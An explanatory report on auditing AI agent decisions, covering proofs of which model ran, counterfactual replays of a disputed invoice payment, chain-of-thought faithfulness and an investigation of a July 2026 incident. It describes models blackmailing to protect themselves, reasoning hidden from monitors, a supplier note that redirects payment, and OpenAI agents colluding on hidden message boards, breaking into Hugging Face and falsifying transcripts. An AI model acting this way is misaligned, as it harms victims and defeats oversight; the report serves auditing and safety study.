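| Proving time on one graphics chip | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds per proof |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB | 8 MB |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply, including random sampling | Random samples of the computation |
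| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but the security proof is unfinished |

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times normal inference. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, which limits the computation needed. The provider also needs 39 minutes, once per model, to commit to the weights. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

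A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving a 16,384-token sequence took 398 seconds, which would cost about 28 cents at the same rate. The purchasing agent's 80-kilobyte prompts would be slightly longer, at roughly 20,000 tokens. Even at 28 cents per call, proving all 100,000 of its model calls in a year would cost about $28,000, while proving the ten calls behind one disputed payment would cost less than $3. A provider with secret weights would have to limit how many proofs it produced, because the weights would leak after about 20,000.

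FlashProve and Sable both prove results for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, so if the provider serves the original, the proof does not show what produced the customer's answer. Sable's version has the same top-scoring token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, which makes it more useful after the fact but weakens the proof. Song's system checks the model that the provider serves, and it rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix calculations, but sampling gives it a different weakness.

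### Committing first and checking a sample

Instead of proving every step, a provider can commit to its intermediate results and let an auditor check some of them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe a system of this kind, AFTune:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. During each run, it saves the activations that pass between blocks of the model's layers, and sends their hashes to the customer.
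3. Later, the customer chooses which blocks to check.
4. An enclave at the provider recalculates those blocks from the saved activations and the committed weights, and reports whether the results match. The customer never sees the weights.

The customer has to keep secret which blocks it will check until it has received the hashes. Otherwise, the provider could compute only those blocks honestly. Checking any one block would expose a provider that substituted another model, because every block would contain errors. If the provider ran the right model and changed only the answer, the error would appear only in the last block.

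Recording slowed the fine-tuning (further training) of a 14-billion-parameter model by a fairly modest 11% to 28%. Rounding is a bigger problem. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, recalculations without any tampering differed so much that an attacker could hide changes within the tolerance. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but providers avoid that format because it makes inference slower and more expensive.

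Verification can take even less computation if the auditor checks only part of the model's work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a provider committed to all the intermediate results of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, and a customer checked one path through them in 12 milliseconds. An older proof system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove the full calculation. A single path covers only a tiny part of the calculation, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

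Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315. Song defends the default by arguing that realistic cheating, such as swapping the model, affects nearly all the computation.

#### What 300 checks can show

An auditor can also sample whole decisions. Suppose 1% of a provider's records name the wrong model, and the auditor fully checks 300 records chosen at random. As with seeded faults, the chance of finding none is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance of catching a false record among the purchasing agent's 10,000 payments a year depends heavily on how many records are false.

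| False records among 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Over 99.9% | About 60 |
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

If the only false record is the one for the 17 March payment, the audit will miss it 97% of the time. A clean sample may make a false record less likely in general, but the auditor has probably never examined the disputed one. An investigator should therefore check that record directly, in addition to any random sample. AFTune allows this if the provider sent its hashes on 17 March and kept the saved activations.

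### How the methods compare

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom to trust | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The recorded output is what version A would be expected to produce | Whoever runs the replay | About one more run | Usable now by anyone with the weights |
| Attestation | Approved code handled the hashed weights, prompt and output | Hardware manufacturer, and often the cloud company | Small to about 50 times, depending on hardware | On sale for some models |
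| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights, usually in whole-number form, give this output | The cryptography and the checking software | About 40 to 95 times inference | Research prototypes |
| Commit and sample | The checked parts match the committed weights | The randomness of the choice, and the enclave or other checker | Modest recording cost, plus each check | Research prototypes |

*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that current methods could prove which version of a model is running, and that such proof is commercially useful. Few customers can ask for it yet. noze finds that the proof available in production is limited to logs, and that even these are off by default on Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models.

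The methods also differ in what has to happen before a dispute. Attestation and commit-and-sample produce no evidence for 17 March unless they were already running that day. Somebody who still has the prompt and the weights can run a replay or generate a zero-knowledge proof later. A weight hash published before 17 March would help with both, because it would stop the provider from presenting different weights afterwards.

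None of the four shows that the model made a good decision. Jin, Duan and colleagues report that their attested filter caught only 54% of unsafe content on a standard test, even though an outsider could verify that it had screened every answer. Similarly, a flawless proof for the second payment would show that certain weights, given the prompt with the supplier's note, produced a request to pay €18,600. It would not show whether the model would have made the same request without the note.

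### Checking whether the update took place

The group that blames the update assumes that the new version handled the second payment. But providers sometimes move customers to a new version gradually, so some requests on 17 March could still have gone to the old one. The investigator should first compare the model identifiers in the responses from before and after 10 March with the provider's deployment log. These records show which version the provider reported using at the time, and a replay can then test that report.

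To find out whether a replay can tell the two versions apart, the investigator should start with payments that nobody disputes. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Replayed prompts | Old version reproduces the recorded output | New version reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 payments from before 10 March | 41 | 3 |
| 50 payments from after 10 March | 2 | 43 |
| The 17 March payment, replayed 50 times | 0 | 38 |

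The first two rows confirm that the model changed around 10 March and that the outputs differ enough to identify the version. In the last row, the new version reproduces the recorded output 76% of the time. The old version never does, so its true rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence. The recorded output is therefore at least about 13 times as likely under the new version as under the old.

The test would not distinguish the two versions if both wrote the same text. This could easily happen with a payment request, which consists mostly of a fixed format, an amount and an account number. If the provider also returned longer reasoning text, that would be more distinctive. The result also depends on the provider running the versions it claims to run, so a cautious investigator would ask for the replay to run in an enclave, with the weights checked against published hashes.

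If the old version handled the payment, the weight update did not cause the decision. If the new version handled it, the update may have caused the decision, and testing this requires replaying the decision while changing one input or component at a time.

### When the old model has been withdrawn

Providers regularly retire old versions, so the one that ran before 10 March may no longer be available by the time anyone investigates. However, a provider can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storage is not a major obstacle, since a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one hard disk.

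The company should ask the provider in writing, as soon as it discovers the double payment, to preserve the old version. A faithful replay needs more than the weights:

- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens
- the inference software and its settings
- access to the same type of chip
- any instructions or filters that the provider added to the company's prompt

If the provider published a hash of these files before retiring the model, anyone could later check that the restored files were the right ones. A provider that will not let outsiders use a retired model could run the replay itself under an auditor's supervision, or leave an encrypted copy with an independent custodian.

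If the old weights no longer exist, the investigator has to rely on evidence created while they did. As Solberg points out, anyone can check a cryptographic proof later without the weights, and the same is true of a signed attestation. The company could also have asked the model trivial questions every day and kept the answers. *One Token Is Enough* investigates whether a model's one-token answers to such questions form a stable fingerprint. The company's records might show a change on 10 March, although this would not prove which version handled any particular payment.

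Even without any of this, the investigator could replay earlier prompts on the new version. If it reproduces most outputs from after 10 March but few from before, that supports the claim that something changed around that date. The replay would not show whether the old version would also have paid twice. The company's records from before 10 March would help answer that only if the old version had ever received a similar note about an invoice it had already paid.

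## Testing what the decision depended on

Suppose the new version did handle the 17 March payment, and the record shows that the supplier's note was in its prompt. The investigator still has to find out what the payment depended on. People use "the basis of a decision" to mean three different things:

- **The information available.** This is everything the model received, including the invoice, the supplier's file with the note, and the lookup result showing that the company had already paid.
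- **The stated reasons.** These are whatever the agent wrote about why it was paying.
- **The factors that changed the outcome.** These are the inputs or components without which the agent would have acted differently.

A good record shows what information the agent had and what reasons it gave, but these may not match the factors that changed the outcome. The agent had the lookup result and paid anyway. It might also have written that it was settling an outstanding invoice, without mentioning the note that led it to think so. Finding out which factors changed the outcome takes an experiment.

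### The but-for test

A common test of whether a factor caused an outcome, in law and in everyday life, is whether the outcome would have happened without it. With a fixed scoring rule, an investigator can change one entry on the application form and recalculate the score. With an AI agent, the investigator can do a counterfactual replay, which runs the same model on the recorded inputs with one of them changed.

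In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma, a Google model, to explain a program containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range for the numbers the function returns. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which does not change what the program does, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The misleading names were therefore a cause of the error.

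Repetition matters because a model's output can vary between identical runs. Suppose an agent pays in 59% of runs with a note and 15.5% without it. An investigator who replays each version once has only about a 50% chance of seeing the agent pay with the note and not without it. In 35% of such pairs the agent pays in neither run, in 9% it pays in both, and in 6% it pays only when the note is missing.

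An agent takes many steps, so a counterfactual replay of the invoice case needs more preparation:

1. Restore everything the agent had received before it read the supplier's file.
2. Remove the note from the file, or leave it in for the comparison group.
3. Let the agent continue to the end of the run, using simulated tools.
4. Record whether it pays, then repeat many times with and without the note.

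The tools have to be simulated because a real payment system would send the money again. The simulation also needs the ledger as it stood on 17 March, since an agent without the note may look up things that the agent in the original run did not. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for such experiments that can replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history or swap the model partway through a run. Shah demonstrates it only with simulated tools.

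*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the method to agents that search for documents. It deletes one of the ten documents the agent saw at a given step, keeps everything before that step, and attributes any later difference to the deleted document alone. This attribution is safe only if rerunning the agent without the deletion would reproduce the original run exactly.

### Four hundred replays of the payment

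The results for the purchasing agent might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Pays the invoice again | Does not pay | Share that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 replays with the note | 118 | 82 | 59.0% |
| 200 replays without the note | 31 | 169 | 15.5% |

When the investigator was identifying the model, the new version reproduced the recorded output in 76% of replays, each of which repeated a single model call. The 59% here is lower. These replays start before the agent reads the supplier's file, so small differences can build up over several calls.

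The note raises the payment rate by 43.5 percentage points. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares that pay with and without the note, and each group has $n$ replays, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$p_1 - p_0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

which gives about 35 to 52 points. With only ten replays in each group, a result of 6 payments against 2 would give an interval of about 1 to 79 points. At $5 per million input tokens, the price that Karvonen and colleagues paid for one of Anthropic's larger models, 400 replays of ten calls each would cost about $400, if each prompt had 20,000 tokens.

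The investigator has to define the outcome before counting. Here it is a second payment of the invoice to any account. In the 31 replays without the note, the agent would have paid the supplier's usual account, because it had no other account number. If the outcome were a payment to the account ending 902, the rate without the note would be zero. The note therefore determined where the money went, but the company's two groups disagree about why the agent paid a second time.

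### The probability that the note was necessary

The 43.5 points describe how the note affects runs in general, whereas the investigator wants to know about one run in which the note was present and the agent did pay. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity for such cases. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did occur. If $x$ means that the note is present, $x'$ that it is absent, and $y$ that the agent pays, the definition is

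$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

where $y'_{x'}$ means that the agent would not have paid if the note had been absent.

Nobody can observe the same run both with and without the note, but the replay counts still put a lower limit on this probability. Imagine 200 possible runs, each of which has a definite outcome with the note and a definite outcome without it. With the note, 118 of them end in payment. Without it, only 31 do, so at most 31 of the 118 would have ended in payment anyway. The other 87 or more needed the note, which is at least 74% of the runs that paid. In general,

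$$PN \ge \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)} = \frac{0.59 - 0.155}{0.59} \approx 0.74$$

The lower limit assumes no confounding, meaning that nothing else that affects payment differs systematically between runs with and without the note. The investigator ensures this in the replays by changing only the note. The 17 March run must also have used the same model version, prompt and settings as the replays. The lower limit is also subject to sampling error, with a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.81.

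If the note never prevents a payment that would otherwise have happened, the probability is exactly 0.74. This assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, is doubtful here because an agent about to pay by mistake might see the note, suspect fraud and stop. If that sometimes happens, fewer than 31 of the 118 runs would have paid without the note, and the true probability is above 0.74. The lower limit of 0.74 holds whether or not the assumption is true.

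The relative risk is the payment rate with the note divided by the rate without it, here 3.8. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above one half, so Tian and Pearl consider the rule a conservative version of "more probable than not".

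The lower limit from a trial alone can be far below the truth. Tian and Pearl invent a drug trial in which 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, which gives a lower limit of only 12.5%. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The 28 non-users who died already account for all of those deaths, so the two users would have lived without the drug, which was therefore necessary for both of their deaths.

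The calculation also assumes that each run would have had a definite outcome without the note. Tian and Pearl warn that this assumption fails for processes with intrinsic randomness, such as those in quantum physics. It is more reasonable for software, whose variation comes from rounding and stored random numbers, even if nobody recorded them all. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reuses a run's recorded random draws with an edited prompt to estimate what that particular run would have done. The purchasing agent ran at temperature zero, so it made no random draws to reuse, and the record doesn't include the rounding differences.

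### Testing the note and the update together

A probability of at least 0.74 that the decision depended on the note does not rule out that it also depended on the update. To test this, the investigator has to replay the same inputs on the old version. Suppose the old version pays in 20 of 200 replays with the note and 2 of 200 without it.

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1% | 10% |
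| New version | 15.5% | 59% |

Going back to the old version while keeping the note would cut the payment rate from 59% to 10%. The same formula then gives a probability of at least 0.83 that the update was necessary. The probabilities for the note and the update add up to more than 1 because both can be necessary for the same payment. With these figures, each group in the company would be right about the cause it suspected but wrong to rule out the other.

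The separate effects cannot serve as shares of the blame. Removing the note lowers the rate by 43.5 points and removing the update lowers it by 49, which together exceed the 58 points between the lowest and highest rates. Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide such a total. It introduces the factors in every possible order and averages the effect of each:

- If the note comes first, it adds 9 points and the update then adds 49.
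- If the update comes first, it adds 14.5 points and the note then adds 43.5.

The averages are about 26 points for the note and 32 for the update, which add up to 58. Averaging is a convention for dividing a joint effect, and the averages should not replace the four measured rates in a report.

Shah checked the method on a simulated run whose outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method assigned those two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step a value of about zero. The sum was 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. This confirms that the arithmetic recovers a known cause in a toy system, but Shah does not report a comparable test on real agents.

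### When either of two causes is enough

The but-for test fails when two factors are each sufficient. Suppose the fraudster had also sent an email with the same request, and the new version paid in 59% of replays after reading the note, the email or both. Deleting only one of them would leave the rate at 59%, so the lower limit on the probability of necessity would be zero for each, even though deleting both would cut the rate to 15.5%.

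The remedy is to remove suspect items in groups. If removing everything that mentions the new account sharply lowers the payment rate, the investigator can restore the items one at a time and see which raise it again. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten items have 1,024 combinations and replaying each one 200 times would take more than 200,000 runs. The Shapley value would divide the effect equally between the note and the email, but Shah's published test covers only causes that have to act together.

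### Edits that spoil the comparison

An edit can change more than the investigator intended. If the investigator deleted the supplier's whole file instead of the note, the agent would have no account to pay and might pay in none of 200 replays. The formula would then give a probability of necessity of 1, but for the file as a whole, which contains the usual bank details. More careful edits can separate the parts of the note:

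| Replacement for the original note | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| A note of similar length about holiday opening hours | Whether the content matters, or any recent note would do |
| The new bank details without the request to resend | The request |
| The request to resend, but to the usual account | The new bank details |

The replacement should be something a supplier could have written, and the investigator should try several wordings. Karvonen and colleagues found that some behaviour changed with almost any rewording. In one story, for example, the main character's name changed from Sarah to Anna. They used AI judges to exclude both these cases and edits that changed several things at once.

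*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against planted instructions, uses a similar comparison while an agent is running. It replays the agent's next action with the original tool result and with a cleaned version. It then repeats both replays with a fixed neutral text in place of the user's request. An action that persists without the user's request but disappears when the tool result is cleaned probably came from the tool result. The replays have no side effects, so an auditor could also run them on the supplier's file afterwards.

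Text that the agent wrote after reading the note can also spoil the comparison. If the investigator deletes the note but keeps a later line saying that the invoice is outstanding, the note can still affect the payment through that line. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in *Thought Branches* with 40 multiple-choice questions. They gave a model a hint towards a wrong answer, chose reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, and moved parts of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more of it they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The replays therefore have to start before the agent reads the file.

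An investigator who edits an agent's reasoning only by hand could also wrongly conclude that a reasoning step had no influence. In two scenarios where models threatened to expose private information, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other runs had effects close to zero. The models often ignored or reversed sentences that did not fit the context. When the researchers instead let the model generate many continuations and kept those with the intended meaning, these had much larger effects, and some eliminated the threats entirely.

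### Stated reasons as evidence

Reading the agent's chain of thought would take far less work. To test whether that text is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a question. They keep the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method to show that models followed cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation does not show that it is complete.

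Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Individual models mentioned the hints that influenced their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Across all models, hints that appealed to consistency were mentioned least often (35.5%). These rates depend on what researchers count as a mention. Three methods of identifying mentions, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, barely above chance.

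How much an investigator can conclude when the agent's reasoning never mentions the note depends on these rates. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the note influenced the payment. If the model mentions 39.7% of influences, the lack of a mention lowers that probability only to 38%. If it mentions 89.9%, the probability falls to 9%. Both figures assume that the model never mentions a note that had no influence, and that a rate measured on multiple-choice questions applies to payments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the known answers in such tests are tied to particular tasks.

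The investigator should also check which text the company kept. Young used a keyword count and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) interprets this 59-point gap as a sign that models omit parts of their reasoning from their answers. A company that stored only the agent's closing message could lose the sentence that pointed to the note.

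A reason that appears in a model's reasoning did not necessarily influence its decision. Macar and colleagues studied four models in a scenario where the models sometimes blackmail a man about an affair, apparently to protect themselves. The reasoning often contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers resampled the text from each sentence onward 100 times, and kept resampling until the idea no longer came back later in the reasoning. Removing the self-preservation sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The stated motive seems to have been mostly a justification for a choice the models would have made anyway, at least in this scenario.

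Asking the agent afterwards why it paid is unlikely to help much more. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, then trained each to predict the other's behaviour using the same data. The models predicted their own behaviour no better than each other's, so there was no sign that they had special access to the causes of their own behaviour.

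Visible reasoning may also be missing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on models that increasingly solve hard problems without it. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down steps, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models and finds that later training can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Deciding to pay an invoice is much easier than solving a competition problem, so a current model could do it without written reasoning. An auditee can also be made to give misleading explanations.

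The chain of thought is still useful for choosing what to test. If the agent wrote that the supplier had asked for a new payment, the investigator should remove the note first.

### Which reasoning steps mattered

Replays can also measure the influence of individual steps in a chain of thought. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each step and had the model finish it 50 times. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the share of runs that reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, a step suggesting that there might be an error in the problem's setup made no difference. A similar-looking step suggesting an error in the position of one point raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

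Du and colleagues then tested whether AI judges could identify the important steps, only about 2% of the total, by reading the text. They scored the judges' rankings on a scale where measurement noise limits even a perfect judge to about 0.6. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that. Trained judges reached 0.28 to 0.30 when the model's final answer was wrong, but no more than 0.10 when it was right. The reasoning came from small models solving mathematics problems, so the scores may differ for a purchasing agent, but they suggest that an auditor who only reads a trace will often misjudge which step mattered.

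In another experiment, Du and colleagues asked a model to judge people's behaviour in 100 real-life stories. When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one important step. That fell to 15% when the prompt suggested an answer, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. In the example they examine closely, the model had effectively settled on its answer before it started to reason.

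A step can score zero even when the logic requires it, because every step scores zero if the model would reach the same answer from any point. *Thought Anchors* (2025) warns that estimates also become unreliable when fewer than about ten of the resampled sentences differ in meaning from the original.

Resampling can reveal influences that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting a different sex or ethnicity. Models almost never mention sex or ethnicity in their reasoning. But the name changed how often the model wrote certain sentences that pushed it towards rejection, such as one calling the applicant overqualified. An auditor who read a single response would see only an ordinary remark about experience.

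### Feature-attribution scores

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For the payment, a method might give the note 0.6, the invoice 0.3 and the lookup result 0.1. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part. SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, instead averages a part's contribution over different combinations of the other parts, based on the Shapley value.

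According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), none of the standard methods shows that a feature caused a prediction unless the user adds strong assumptions about how the data arose. A score of 0.6 for the note would not mean that deleting it makes payment 60% less likely. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how to check scores for documents in a prompt directly, by removing the highest-ranked documents and measuring how much less likely the original response becomes. For a single disputed payment, this check is close to a counterfactual replay.

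In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution scores with measured effects inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activations into many features, each of which should ideally stand for one concept. Three attribution methods scored how much each of 116 features contributed to judging whether a film review was positive. The researchers then altered each feature and measured the change in the model's output.

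The methods' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at no more than 0.28. Agreement among the three methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. Part of the mismatch may come from the experiment, because the scores explained a separate classifier trained on the features, while the effects were measured in GPT-2 itself.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the methods on sentences with a known cause. The scores distinguished the features that had changed from other features 79% of the time when they added a phrase expressing an opinion, but 52% of the time when they deleted the only opinion word. Chance is 50%. If this also holds for larger models, attribution might detect the influence of a note in the supplier's file but not the effect of a missing warning.

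Some newer methods attribute an agent's actions to earlier steps in its run. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that an action may have several sources, so the auditor should specify which aspect to explain. For the invoice, "why this account?" and "why pay again?" could have different answers. The paper's benchmark labels the correct source step for each question, using software to produce the labels and people to check them. A high score therefore shows agreement with those labels, but an auditor would still need a replay to confirm that the step changed the action.

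### Readings of internal activations

Other tools are designed to read what a model represents internally while it works. Karvonen and colleagues tested three: a sparse autoencoder and two models trained to answer questions about activations or describe them in words. An AI predictor was given a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and judged whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The researchers had already run the edits, so they knew the answers.

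None of the tools improved on a predictor that saw only the transcript, for either of two target models or with predictors from any of three vendors. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. In a sample of edits that changed the behaviour, the word-based descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. For the 17 March payment, such a tool might report that the model represented "new bank details" and "payment due", which the investigator could already guess from the prompt.

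The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves unusual concepts in a model's activations that are absent from the prompt, so a tool can find the behaviour by looking for such concepts. A mistake that was not planted may depend on an ordinary part of the prompt and leave no unusual concepts to find.

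Changing activations gives stronger evidence than reading them because it is an experiment on the model. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed internal features that seemed to represent particular names while GPT-2 chose a name to complete each sentence. Removing a feature weakened the model's preference for its name and had almost no effect on other sentences. Even with the five most selective features removed together, the model got 98.4% of the sentences right, so the features contributed to the answers but were seldom necessary.

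Only the provider could run such tests on the purchasing agent's model, and it has an interest in the result because the update is one of the possible causes. The company can run the counterfactual replays itself as long as the provider still offers the model version that made the payment.

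## A full investigation: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company. Outside researchers investigated, but they could not replay most of the agents' decisions because OpenAI had restricted access to the model mainly responsible. They instead reconstructed the events from stored transcripts and messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they did this and what went wrong during the investigation.

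OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a research model that it did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them, often stuck on impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal server. Between 10 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its production systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

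### The terms of the inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was any of them in use outside testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
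3. In what order did the key actions happen?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did different instances of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The others resemble questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post on investigating such incidents. The agreement excluded three topics from that post: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the extent of the damage.

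OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network, but both fell outside the agreed dates.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. It also withheld some facts about how it had trained the research model. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI commented on drafts.

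The investigators took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They could not query the research model, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

### Assembling the record

The investigators received the transcripts in stages, and the early batches turned out to be seriously incomplete.

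| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Search for signs of the break-in | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | As before | Writers of about 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Added every ExploitGym run by the two models that mentioned the main message board | Over 90% of activity on the board |

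The first method of selection picked only transcripts that already looked suspicious. On their second visit, the investigators chose 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writer of only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated the true figure at roughly 30%, because the search missed some matches, and invited the investigators back to work with a fuller set of transcripts.

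The other main source was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The messages were terse and hard to understand alone, so the investigators traced them to the agents that had written and read them, and used the surrounding transcripts as context. On the third visit, with the fuller set, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They had previously thought it was a stage of some joint project.

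#### Estimating what was missing

To measure the completeness of the final set, the investigators drew another 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July. An AI agent then searched all the transcripts for the point at which an agent had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, in several cases because the transcript ended too early or because a reset had wiped part of it. It could not trace the last message at all. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, probably because one message appears in two categories.)

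Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it. These figures come from a sample of 100, so by the 95% bounds used earlier for seeded faults, the true values could be as low as about 95% and 87%. A separate estimate, based on how often resets occurred, suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the activity, which fits the result.

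The check starts from messages on the main board, so it cannot detect agents that never wrote there. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the server. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not examine it closely. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services.

#### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. But the real time often appeared during a run, for instance in a website's reply. The investigators used these times as fixed points and spaced the steps evenly between them.

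They tested the method by hiding one fixed point at a time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Fixed points tend to cluster, so this test reveals little about accuracy over long gaps. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, ten fixed points and ten estimates. The fixed points were right to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. Checking only ten estimates can't rule out that up to 26% of all estimates are worse than that, so the order of two events a few minutes apart is often uncertain.

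#### Whether the record was genuine

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. Hashing and signing the transcripts afterwards would not have exposed them.

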